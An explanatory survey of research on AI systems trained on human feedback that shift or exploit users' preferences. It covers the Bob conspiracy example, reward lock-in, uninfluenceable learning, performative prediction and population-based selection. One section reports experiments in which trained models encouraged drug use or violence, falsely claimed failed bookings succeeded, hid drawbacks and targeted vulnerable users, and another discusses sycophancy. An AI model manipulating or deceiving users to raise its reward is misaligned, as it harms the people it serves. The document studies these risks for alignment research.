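*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses a very short window on real human feedback. A person watches an AI agent at work and scores it continuously. Her standards drift as she watches, so the method compares only scores from the same five seconds and treats her standard as fixed during that time. It counts two scores as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the range. The short window removes nearly all the drift from the comparisons. Ten scores give 45 comparisons, but these contain much less information than 45 independent ones. The method then trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the comparisons from all the windows, so it still assumes that the person's relative judgements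 stay the same throughout.

Product recommendation offers plenty of timestamped data. *MEMOIR* (2026) tests a drift-aware recommender on Amazon reviews, grouping users by how much their tastes changed. It hypothesizes that its method helps most when tastes move in one direction and may do harm when they swing back and forth. The worked example supports this hypothesis. If the share preferring A went from 60% to 55% and back every few weeks, the latest ratings would predict next month's preferences no better than older ones, and dropping the older ones would only add noise.

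The best real example of a drift that matters despite being small relative to the noise comes from scientists scoring research ideas. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists at Duke University to score ideas from 0 to 10 twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a scientist scored six ideas from an AI system and, without being told, the same human-written idea. In between, the team fitted the system's evaluator to the first scores and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas.

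The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the score for the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each scientist's change on the repeated idea, the apparent gain from learning the scientists' preferences became a loss of 0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero. The drift was smaller than the measurement error in a single score, which was 1.6 points, but larger than the improvement the team was trying to detect. These scores were absolute judgements, and the weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity showed no significant change. Similarly, Arena's voters became harsher while their ranking of the models held steady.

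The study doesn't show whether the system improved. The 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to +0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. The rise in the repeated idea's score isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.12), because the average over 63 people has a standard error of 0.28. By the usual standards, reliably detecting a drift of 0.44 points would take about 200 scientists.

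## What changes when a model is trained on longer interactions?

Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please, but the models they judged were frozen and could not have learned to cause this. A model trained on longer interactions can learn to change people's preferences. If its reward depends on what a person will think ten turns from now, a way of talking that makes her easier to please earns more reward, and training makes it more common. The rates of preference change measured on Arena are then a poor guide, because they come from models that earned no reward for changing anyone's preferences.

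### A decision process in which the reward changes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

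S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state. This probability depends on the action, so the system can change the person as well as the world. If Θ contains only one cognitive state, the result is an ordinary decision process with fixed preferences.

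If θ can change, every step has several possible scores, and the developer has to choose which ones to add up. The real-time objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, and the initial-reward objective scores every step by the preferences she started with:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

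H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards are added up. The two sums are equal if preferences never change, so a developer who assumes fixed preferences can pick one without noticing the choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him the theories and his natural self if it did nothing. Natural Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100.

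Under the real-time objective, a system that shows the theories at every step loses 100 on the first step and earns 100 on each later one. Its total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Steps that count | Show theories every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob becomes worthwhile once the horizon reaches three steps. Over ten steps, influencing him scores 800 points under the real-time objective but −1,000 under his initial preferences.

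Replacing −100 with a larger fixed penalty, to reflect how much Bob hates the idea, would only delay the point at which influencing him increases total reward. To prevent that influence over ten steps, natural Bob would have to score the first exposure below −800, and over 100 steps, below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Natural Bob would have to exaggerate his objection in proportion to the horizon, and the converted Bob could exaggerate in return.

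They also apply the same numbers to a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. This annoys her at first, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would accept this. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no calculation based on these rewards alone can justify the trainer's nudges while ruling out the conspiracy theories.

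### When the horizon gets longer

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the real-time objective. It applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where the person has just two possible cognitive states, initial and influenced. Transitions must be deterministic. The person must leave her initial cognitive state only if the system takes a particular action in a world state it can reach, and she must never return. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem requires some policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and some positive ε such that

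$$\bar r(\pi, s'_{\text{infl}}, \theta_{\text{infl}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

where s′_infl is the world state just after the influence, s₀ is the starting state, and Π₀ is the set of policies that never influence her. In other words, the best long-run average without influence must be lower than what the system can get afterwards. If so, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences the person.

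The proof follows the same reasoning as the calculation for Bob. Reaching the moment of influence takes a fixed number of steps and sacrifices a limited amount of reward, while the later advantage grows with every step. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's case doesn't meet them, because he returns to his natural self when the system stops, but influencing him still increases total reward.

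The theorem doesn't give the required horizon length, which depends on how large the initial loss of reward is relative to the gain per step. Real training also may not find the optimal policy. The theorem uses undiscounted rewards, whereas many systems multiply each later reward by a discount factor. Discounting removes the incentive to influence people only if it is steep. With an unlimited horizon, influencing Bob yields more reward than not influencing him at any discount factor above 0.55, and practitioners commonly use 0.9 or more.

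Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

Training on longer interactions makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's view of a complicated subject takes 20 messages, a model trained on five-message conversations never does it during training, so it can't learn that doing so increases its reward.

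Training on longer interactions also makes more of the possible influence worthwhile. The system could influence Bob in a single step, but it needs three steps to make up for the reward it loses by doing so.

But training over a longer horizon can also reveal harms that are missed over a short one. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now than ordinary news, but it disillusions the user, who then engages less with everything. Suppose news earns 2 points a step from a trusting user, clickbait earns 3, and a disillusioned user gives 1 point whatever she sees. A system that counts only the current step chooses clickbait. Over three steps, however, starting with clickbait earns 5 points, while showing news throughout earns 6. Training on one step at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid harmful influence.

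Even the far-sighted system's best three-step plan ends in clickbait (news, news, clickbait, for 7 points), because the damage from the last headline falls outside the horizon. A system that always plans several steps ahead, instead of planning for a fixed end, avoids this problem.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that the same change could reward slower forms of influence, such as encouraging addictive use. A horizon can also be unsafe even if a shorter one and a longer one are both safe. In one of their constructed examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

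A system that makes one choice at a time can still have a longer horizon. For example, a recommender may choose a single video but rank the candidates by how long the user is likely to keep watching that day. Carroll and colleagues show that if the developer keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained on the whole session. In practice, predictions are imperfect and users' circumstances change, so nobody knows how close real recommenders come to that policy.

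### Reward lock-in

Under the initial-reward objective, the system can't raise its score by changing the preferences that determine it, but it can entrench the preferences people had when the reward was learned. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob starts as his natural self, the best policy is to leave him alone forever. But if the developer learns the reward from Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step and, if he happens to recover, to convert him again regardless of what he then wants.

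Lock-in is worse than a model going out of date because the system's behaviour also keeps people's preferences from changing. An outdated assistant keeps giving long answers to people who have started to prefer short ones, but it doesn't stop them from changing their minds.

Bob's conversion is a side effect of the system showing him theories that his earlier self scored highly. In another example, based on the cooperative cooking video game Overcooked, the system scores higher by preventing change. A player initially enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes her like it more. If she puts one onion in a pot, she will start to value both tasks equally and may spend her time on onions, which scores lower by her original preferences. A robot that maximises those preferences would therefore get in her way to stop her from adding that first onion.

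The opposite problem can occur when an assistant maximises a person's initial preferences. Derek wants above all to become a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. The assistant encourages him to become one and then keeps him at it, even though each further step is worth −10 under his new preferences. The initial-reward objective therefore doesn't rule out influence, even influence away from the preferences it maximises.

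Carroll and colleagues use these deliberately simple examples to prove that each failure is possible, but the examples don't show how often it happens. The case for lock-in is also weaker when a person's preferences have little effect on what happens next. An assistant can't raise its score by keeping the user fond of long answers if the conversation ends after one answer. But if the user can interrupt, ask for a shorter version or leave, her preferences affect the assistant's later scores, and preventing them from changing may raise those scores.

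### Finished answers and live conversations

Ordinary RLHF looks very different from Bob's case because raters judge finished answers before the optimisation run begins, so nothing the language model writes during that run can earn a higher score by changing their minds. The stationary-preference assumption even offers some protection here, since a fixed score doesn't rise when people's opinions change.

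Carroll and colleagues informally match common training set-ups with the preferences those set-ups serve. The matches depend on what counts as a step, and the table simplifies them.

| Training set-up | Preferences that determine the score | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on single answers | the rater's, after reading the answer | one answer |
| Long simulated conversations scored by a reward model learned beforehand | the user's, when the reward was learned | many turns |
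| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every turn, added up | the user's at each turn | many turns |
| One verdict on a whole conversation | the user's at the end | the whole conversation |

Even when a person rates only finished answers, an answer can influence her as she reads it by flattering her, sounding more authoritative than it should, or leaving out inconvenient facts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be one way to understand sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. But a single answer only has to sway one choice, and the rater may notice this when she reads the alternative. Over a conversation, a system can ask questions, find out what works on this particular person, and return to a subject. If she gives one rating at the end, the system can use all the earlier turns to influence it.

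Freezing the reward model doesn't remove the problem if it takes the whole conversation as input. Suppose it has learned from many users' ratings that people who have begun to repeat conspiracy theories rate further conspiracy theories highly. The reward function is fixed, but the language model can get its highest scores by steering the user into talking like those people. The matches in the table assume, among other things, that the conversation reveals the user's cognitive state. This assumption holds more closely the better a reward model infers that state from the conversation.

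Longer interactions also weaken the protection that comparisons provide against changes in absolute judgements. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, one can add any amount to all the scores for a prompt without changing the fit:

$$r'(x,a) = r(x,a) + c(x)$$

For single answers, c(x) is the same whatever the model writes, so it has no effect on training. Over several turns, each prompt x includes the conversation so far, so the model's earlier answers help determine it. The sum of the c(x) terms then depends on what the model does, but the comparisons contain no information about those terms.

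In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. After being influenced, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. In both states, she prefers by five points that the system do nothing. But if each step is scored by her preferences at that step, doing nothing for ten steps earns 50 points, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185. The system earns more by changing her into someone who gives higher scores, against her preferences both before and after the change.

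Thumbs-up ratings would carry this difference in level into training. Comparisons of single turns would recover the five-point gap but leave the difference in level undetermined, so the reward model might shrink, enlarge or reverse it. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having people compare whole conversations that began with the same prompt. The unknown amount then cancels again, although each conversation may still have changed the person judging it.

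### Learning that the system cannot steer

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while optimising it. Such a system can raise its score either by satisfying the reward function or by influencing which one it learns.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward it arrives at depends only on facts that were settled before the system acted. The system can discover those facts but can't change them. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a blog post on the idea, expresses this as a requirement that an equivalent description of the problem exists in which the initial state determines the reward. In terms of probabilities, the condition is

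$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where h is the history of actions and observations, and μ is one of the possible worlds the system might be in. Each world fixes the probability of each reward function R in advance, so the history matters only as evidence about which world is the real one. *Reward function learning* compares this to looking up what is right on a read-only list.

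A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the system can't change what it should expect to learn on average. Suppose half of an assistant's users want long answers and half want short ones. If the assistant asks a leading question that makes 90% say "short", it has rigged the process. If it records the opposite of every reply, it still ends up with half of each, so the process can be unriggable even though the assistant is wrong about every user. Armstrong and colleagues find that a system can sometimes invert an unriggable process like this, and it may benefit from doing so if the reversed wishes are easier to satisfy. If the process is riggable, the system may even take actions that are sure to lose reward under every possible reward function in order to push the learning in a convenient direction.

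A closed set of ratings comes close to being uninfluenceable, because the language model can't alter it. Live thumbs-ups don't meet this condition, because the conversation affects what the user says she wants. A developer could restore uninfluenceability by training the model on a target the conversation can't change, such as what the user wanted in January. But that is the initial-reward objective, which risks locking the user into her old preferences. Uninfluenceability removes the system's direct reason to steer what it learns, though it doesn't settle whether January's preferences are the right target.

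It is also hard to achieve because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the developer has to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. For example, if the system is supposed to learn by asking a parent, the developer has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the system can't satisfy the definitions some other way.

### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained on feedback from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. The same model also simulated the users and their feedback, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback in conversations about risky choices. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and labelled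 those that had gone especially well or badly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the next version on these conversations using KTO, a method that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons between pairs. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings. No conversation ran longer than two turns, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme, which fits the lesson of the clickbait example. The model's behaviour towards the user differed between the four settings.

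| Setting | What the model learned to do | What it changed in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | encourage drug use, violence or theft that the user already felt drawn to | little, since she already wanted approval |
| Political questions | agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme | little, since she already held it |
| Booking a ticket | claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | her belief about the booking, or possibly her wish to travel |
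| Advice on a risky choice | leave out the drawbacks so that she tried it | her decision, and then her later ratings |

In the first two settings, the model exploited preferences that the user already had. The assumption that these preferences were fixed was correct, but it didn't prevent the harm. The harm occurred because a thumbs-up measured whether the answer felt good to the user, which is a poor guide to whether it benefited her.

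The false booking changes what the user believes. Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include changes in belief, but the user still wants a ticket and will be angry when she finds out she doesn't have one. The model's other tactic is closer to changing a preference. When a booking failed, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If she gave up the trip, she would be satisfied without a ticket.

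Advice on risky choices comes closest to Bob's case. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model's first message can therefore raise later ratings by changing the person who gives them. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, though they suggest that a model could learn to identify users for whom such choices do feel good in the short term.

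The people in these experiments were simulated, and how easily their wishes changed depended on the language models that played them and the instructions those models received. The experiments therefore show that training can produce and strengthen influence when that influence is rewarded, but not how far real users' preferences would move or how long the change would last.

In another experiment, only a small share of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful answers. The team gave these users backgrounds that hinted they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave the others ones suggesting independence. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. This kind of harm would hardly show up in users' average preferences. If all of those 2% reversed their preferences, the share of users who favour an answer would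 move by at most two percentage points, which is within the Arena limit on relative judgements over eight months.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even though the model scored better on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Researchers would have to test people outside the conversation to tell whether the assistant had changed their preferences or only exploited existing ones. Participants could use the trained assistant for several weeks, then compare answers from an unrelated source. A control group that had not used the assistant would compare the same answers. If the assistant had only exploited existing preferences, the two groups should choose alike. A difference would show that it had influenced participants' preferences,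 and a second test some months later would show whether the influence persists.

Cursor's coding model already trains on the reactions of real users, most of which arrive within an hour of an edit. That leaves little time for a programmer's preferences to change, but such early reactions also miss problems that take weeks to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. Suppose the company instead rewarded the model when programmers were still using it three months later. Bad code would then reduce the model's reward if it drove customers away. But the model could also increase its reward by making programmers dependent on it, for example by writing code that they couldn't easily maintain without its help.

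## Does the error accumulate from one model to the next?

Critics of the assumption that preferences stay fixed worry that its errors build up from one model to the next. Cursor retrains its coding models within hours, and most companies replace their assistants within months. Whether the errors build up depends largely on why people's preferences change.

Suppose the share of people who prefer long answers falls by one percentage point per model generation because more people read on their phones. A model trained at the start of a generation is one point out of date by the end. The developer then collects new ratings, which reflect the change, and the next model starts with no error. After ten generations, the error is still at most one point. Error from outside drift builds up only if the developer keeps all its old ratings and weights them equally. By the tenth model, the average rating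 is 4.5 generations old, so the model starts 4.5 points behind, and the gap grows by half a point per generation.

New ratings can't correct a model's error once the raters have come to prefer it. Suppose the current model pads its answers slightly more than people want, and people get used to the padding. The next ratings accurately record a stronger preference for long answers, and the next model learns it. In this way, part of each model's error carries over to the next model.

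### A simple model of feedback

Take the share of people who would prefer the long answer if no assistant had influenced anyone. Write e for the gap between that share and the one a model has learned. Suppose a fraction r of one model's error passes into the preferences of the people who rate the next model, and each round of training adds a new error of one percentage point:

$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + 0.01$$

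The table shows illustrative errors for different values of r, assuming the first model has an error of 0.01.

| r | Error after 10 generations | After 20 generations | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | never |

If r is below 1, the error levels off at 0.01/(1 − r). This final error is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1, doubling from 0.10 at r = 0.9 to 0.20 at r = 0.95. If r is above 1, each generation adds more error than the last, though this can't continue forever because a share can't exceed 100%. If people tire of whatever the assistant gives them most, r can be negative. At r = −0.5, the error settles at about 0.007, compared with 0.01 without feedback.

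The illustration assumes that every new error is in the same direction. If the new errors were random, with a typical size of one point, they would partly cancel out. At r = 0.9, the typical accumulated error would settle at about 2.3 points rather than 10.

Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem. In this illustration, every model is one point away from the preferences of the people who rated its training data, whatever the value of r. A developer who tests each new model on held-out ratings from the same people sees an error of one point each time, even if the model is now 16 points away from their uninfluenced preferences.

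### What sets r

The value of r depends on how strongly an error changes the model's answers, how much those answers change people's preferences, whether those changes last until the next ratings are collected, and how many of the new ratings come from the people affected. One company's errors can also spread to a rival's model if both companies hire raters who use the same assistants.

Training can make the first of these effects large. Suppose there are two answers, one long and one short, the reference model gives them equally often, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. If raters split evenly, the trained model also gives each answer half the time. An error that raises measured support for the long answer from 50% to 51% raises its share to 60%. So if all the new ratings come from the assistant's users, r stays below 1 only if a ten-point change in the answers moves their preferences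 by less than one point. The effect is much weaker when there is a clear majority. At 60% support, the trained model gives the long answer 98% of the time, and another one-point error adds about 0.6 points.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to estimate r from three successive models. In its basic model, each generation learns a fixed signal plus r times what the previous generation learned. If three successive models learn reward gaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 between the long and short answers, the second change is half the first, so r is 0.5. The fixed signal is then 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the gap will settle at 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

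Hardt's analysis of changing environments implies that outside drift can distort this estimate. If steady outside drift produced the gaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the method would give r = 1 even if the models had no influence at all. A developer would need other data, such as ratings from people who haven't used the assistant, to separate influence from drift. Hardt's work is theoretical and gives no measured value of r for a real system.

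### When retraining converges

The formal theory of such loops is called performative prediction, because a prediction can help bring about the outcome it describes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss ℓ (a measure of prediction error) on the data its predecessor brought about:

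$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if this procedure gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the distributions of data they bring about differ by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.
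- Joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. Moving either the parameters or a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If γ is positive, the loss has one clear minimum and no flat stretches.

The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

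If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εβ. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. The ratio is an upper limit on the counterpart of r in the recursion.

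Convergence can still be slow. If the gap to the stable model shrinks by 10% per round, closing 90% of the gap takes about 22 rounds, or 11 years with a new model every six months.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is not met. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An assistant could face the same problem if its users wanted long answers whenever it gave mostly short ones, and short answers whenever it gave mostly long ones. Each new model would fit the preferences users had under the previous model, so retraining would keep alternating between long and short answers.

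This theorem doesn't directly cover the reward models behind real assistants. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula means minimising a logistic loss, which isn't strongly convex without an added penalty, and a neural network's loss generally isn't convex. Retraining may still converge, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it isn't guaranteed to if any of the three assumptions fails.

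### Stronger influence and outside drift

In the original theory, the same model always brings about the same data, so preferences can't also drift for outside reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for both. If a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the condition becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

where α is the smallest such share in any round. Suppose the original ratio is 1.1, too high for the guarantee. If a fifth of the ratings in every round come from people the assistant hasn't influenced, it falls to 0.88. The stable model itself still moves as outside conditions change. The bound on that movement contains the same factor of 1/(1 − r) as the recursion, so strong feedback can magnify outside drift as well as training errors.

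Hardt goes further and shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is much stronger than the fixed signal. Write s for that signal and δ for the weight of a penalty on large predictions. For a model f trained on squared error,

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + r f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This converges if r lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the positive feedback is. But the model gets the size of the signal wrong. With r = 2 and δ = 4, it settles at a third of s. Hardt says that retraining recovers the signal's direction but not its absolute value. He suggests that if 90% of what determines a click is the platform's own ranking and 10% is the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

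Without a penalty, the same recursion applies to reward gaps in a logistic model if the assistant's influence adds to them in proportion. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the long answer if no assistant had influenced them. With r = 0.5, that share settles at 69%, and with r = 0.9 it settles at 98%. Most people prefer the long answer throughout, but at r = 0.9 a mild preference becomes nearly unanimous.

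Hardt's result is less reassuring if influence is stronger for some traits than for others. Suppose people value accuracy twice as much as warmth, with signals of 1 and 0.5, and an assistant can change how much they value warmth but not accuracy. If r is 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth, the learned weights settle at 1 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, which reverses the original order. The fixed signal also may not match what people want. If unclear instructions lead every group of raters to reward length, that bias is part of the signal, and retraining preserves it.

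Another way to guarantee stability is to choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that the successive models from any no-regret algorithm form a stable mixture, however strongly people respond. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data has no regret. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, its models settle near one half.

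Keeping all the old data therefore helps with feedback, but it leaves a model further behind outside drift and can slow the correction of existing errors. Hardt analyses language models that train partly on text from earlier models, and the same arithmetic would apply to AI raters that copy the last model's preferences. If 10% of each round's data is new human data and the developer discards older rounds, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds, compared with about 81% if the developer keeps everything.

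*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) counts how many models a developer has to release to find a stable mixture. Farina and Perdomo argue that releases are often scarcer than data, since a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. For convex losses, their method needs roughly d log(1/ε′) releases, where d is the number of parameters and ε′ is the tolerance, or how far the result may be from perfect stability. With eight parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 37 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With billions of parameters, as in a large reward model, it is billions of releases, far more than any developer could make. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small, though real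 systems may be easier.

### Repeated RLHF with fixed preferences

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested on actual language models whether repeated retraining prevents over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward model's scores without improving the answers. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 prompts. The researchers used a much larger "gold" reward model, in place of human raters, to choose between the answers in each pair, and trained a small reward model on those choices. They then trained the 410-million-parameter language model against the small reward model.

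Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold scores fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. When the language model was restarted each round, the gold scores stayed positive by the fourth round, even far from the starting point. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

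The result depended on which weights each round started from. Restarting each round from the language model before any RLHF was the most reliable option. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the model never recovered from over-optimisation in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the old and new weights helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. In these experiments, errors could therefore carry over through the model's weights without any change in preferences.

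The gold reward model stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't test what happens when raters adapt to the assistant. Its good results may partly depend on this. Combining the ratings from all four rounds worked best, but the gold model's old ratings were still as valid as its new ones. Restarting the language model also wouldn't correct an error that had passed into people's preferences. A study could test this with a gold model whose preferences shift towards the answers it has recently scored, and a fixed copy to measure the shift.

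Wolf and colleagues say their procedure isn't guaranteed to converge at the rate in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, even when preferences are fixed. Each reward model affects the next round's data by changing the answers the language model gives. A small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best answers, so there may be no small value of ε that limits the effect. The jump from 51% support to a 60% share of answers is a mild example of this.

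### Stable but wrong

A loop that converges may still settle on a result people wouldn't have chosen. Suppose 52% of people would prefer long answers if an assistant gave long and short answers equally often, and every ten-point rise in the share of long answers adds two points to the percentage who prefer them. The developer trains each new model on current preferences, again with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference model that gives long and short answers equally often.

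| First ratings | Where preferences settle | Long answers from the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 52% prefer the long answer | 62% | 99% |
| 45% prefer it, because of an unlucky sample | 43% | 6% |

In the second case, a sampling error in the first batch of ratings changed the assistant, the assistant changed its users, and later ratings then matched the error. Collecting a million new ratings wouldn't help, because by then 57% of people really do prefer short answers. Retraining produces the same model. Both outcomes are performatively stable, and the developer can't tell from current ratings alone that a different start would have led to the other one.

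Whether the second outcome is a failure depends on which preferences count. The model serves its current users well, and they may be content with short answers. But short answers would have been less popular if users had seen an even mix. Retraining can't settle this because each round treats the latest preferences as correct.

Choosing the model with the lowest loss after people have responded doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative optimality and use a coin-tossing example to show that it differs from stability. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the model's prediction can raise that figure. With moderate influence, the stable model predicts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The performatively optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the actual figure to only 77%. Its prediction is further from the actual frequency,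 but the coin has become more predictable, so the squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. If the coin represents a person's choices, the model has lowered its loss by making her easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. But both standards evaluate a model on people's behaviour after the model has influenced it, so neither measures how much that behaviour has changed.

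### Selection between models

A developer can reward influence even if it trains every model to care only about the current step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study a version of population-based training in which a developer trains many models at once and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models whose earlier actions have made their present task easier tend to survive.

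One experiment tested this with a simple game in which a model plays against its own past choices. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. A model that always cooperates therefore earns more than one that always defects, but training that counts only the current reward should teach a model to defect. Ordinary training of this kind did produce defection. When training also selected among a population of models, they often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and models were replaced frequently.

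This happened even when the team selected after every step. A model that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it already has the benefit when the models are compared. Q-learning, a standard learning method, made the same mistake without any selection in three of the five runs shown.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated news recommenders whose users became more interested in any topic shown prominently. They scored each recommender only on how accurately it predicted clicks. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and more overall. Once accuracy passed 60%, selection also caused larger changes at the same level of accuracy. The simulation made some change inevitable, so it shows that selection can increase influence, but not how much influence real recommenders have.

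Companies do something similar when they compare versions of an assistant on live users and release the more popular one. Suppose two versions give equally good answers, but one gradually makes its users easier to please. A one-day comparison would show no difference. If each user keeps the same version for a month, the one that changes its users gets more thumbs-ups and the company releases it. The length of the comparison then acts like an optimisation horizon, even if the company trained both versions on single answers with a fixed reward model.

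Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the models between environments, so that one model's influence benefited the next model to arrive. A company could do the same by regularly switching users between versions. Moving the models nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in the simulated recommender. They also distinguish removing the incentive to change people's preferences from giving a system an incentive to preserve them, which would risk reward lock-in.

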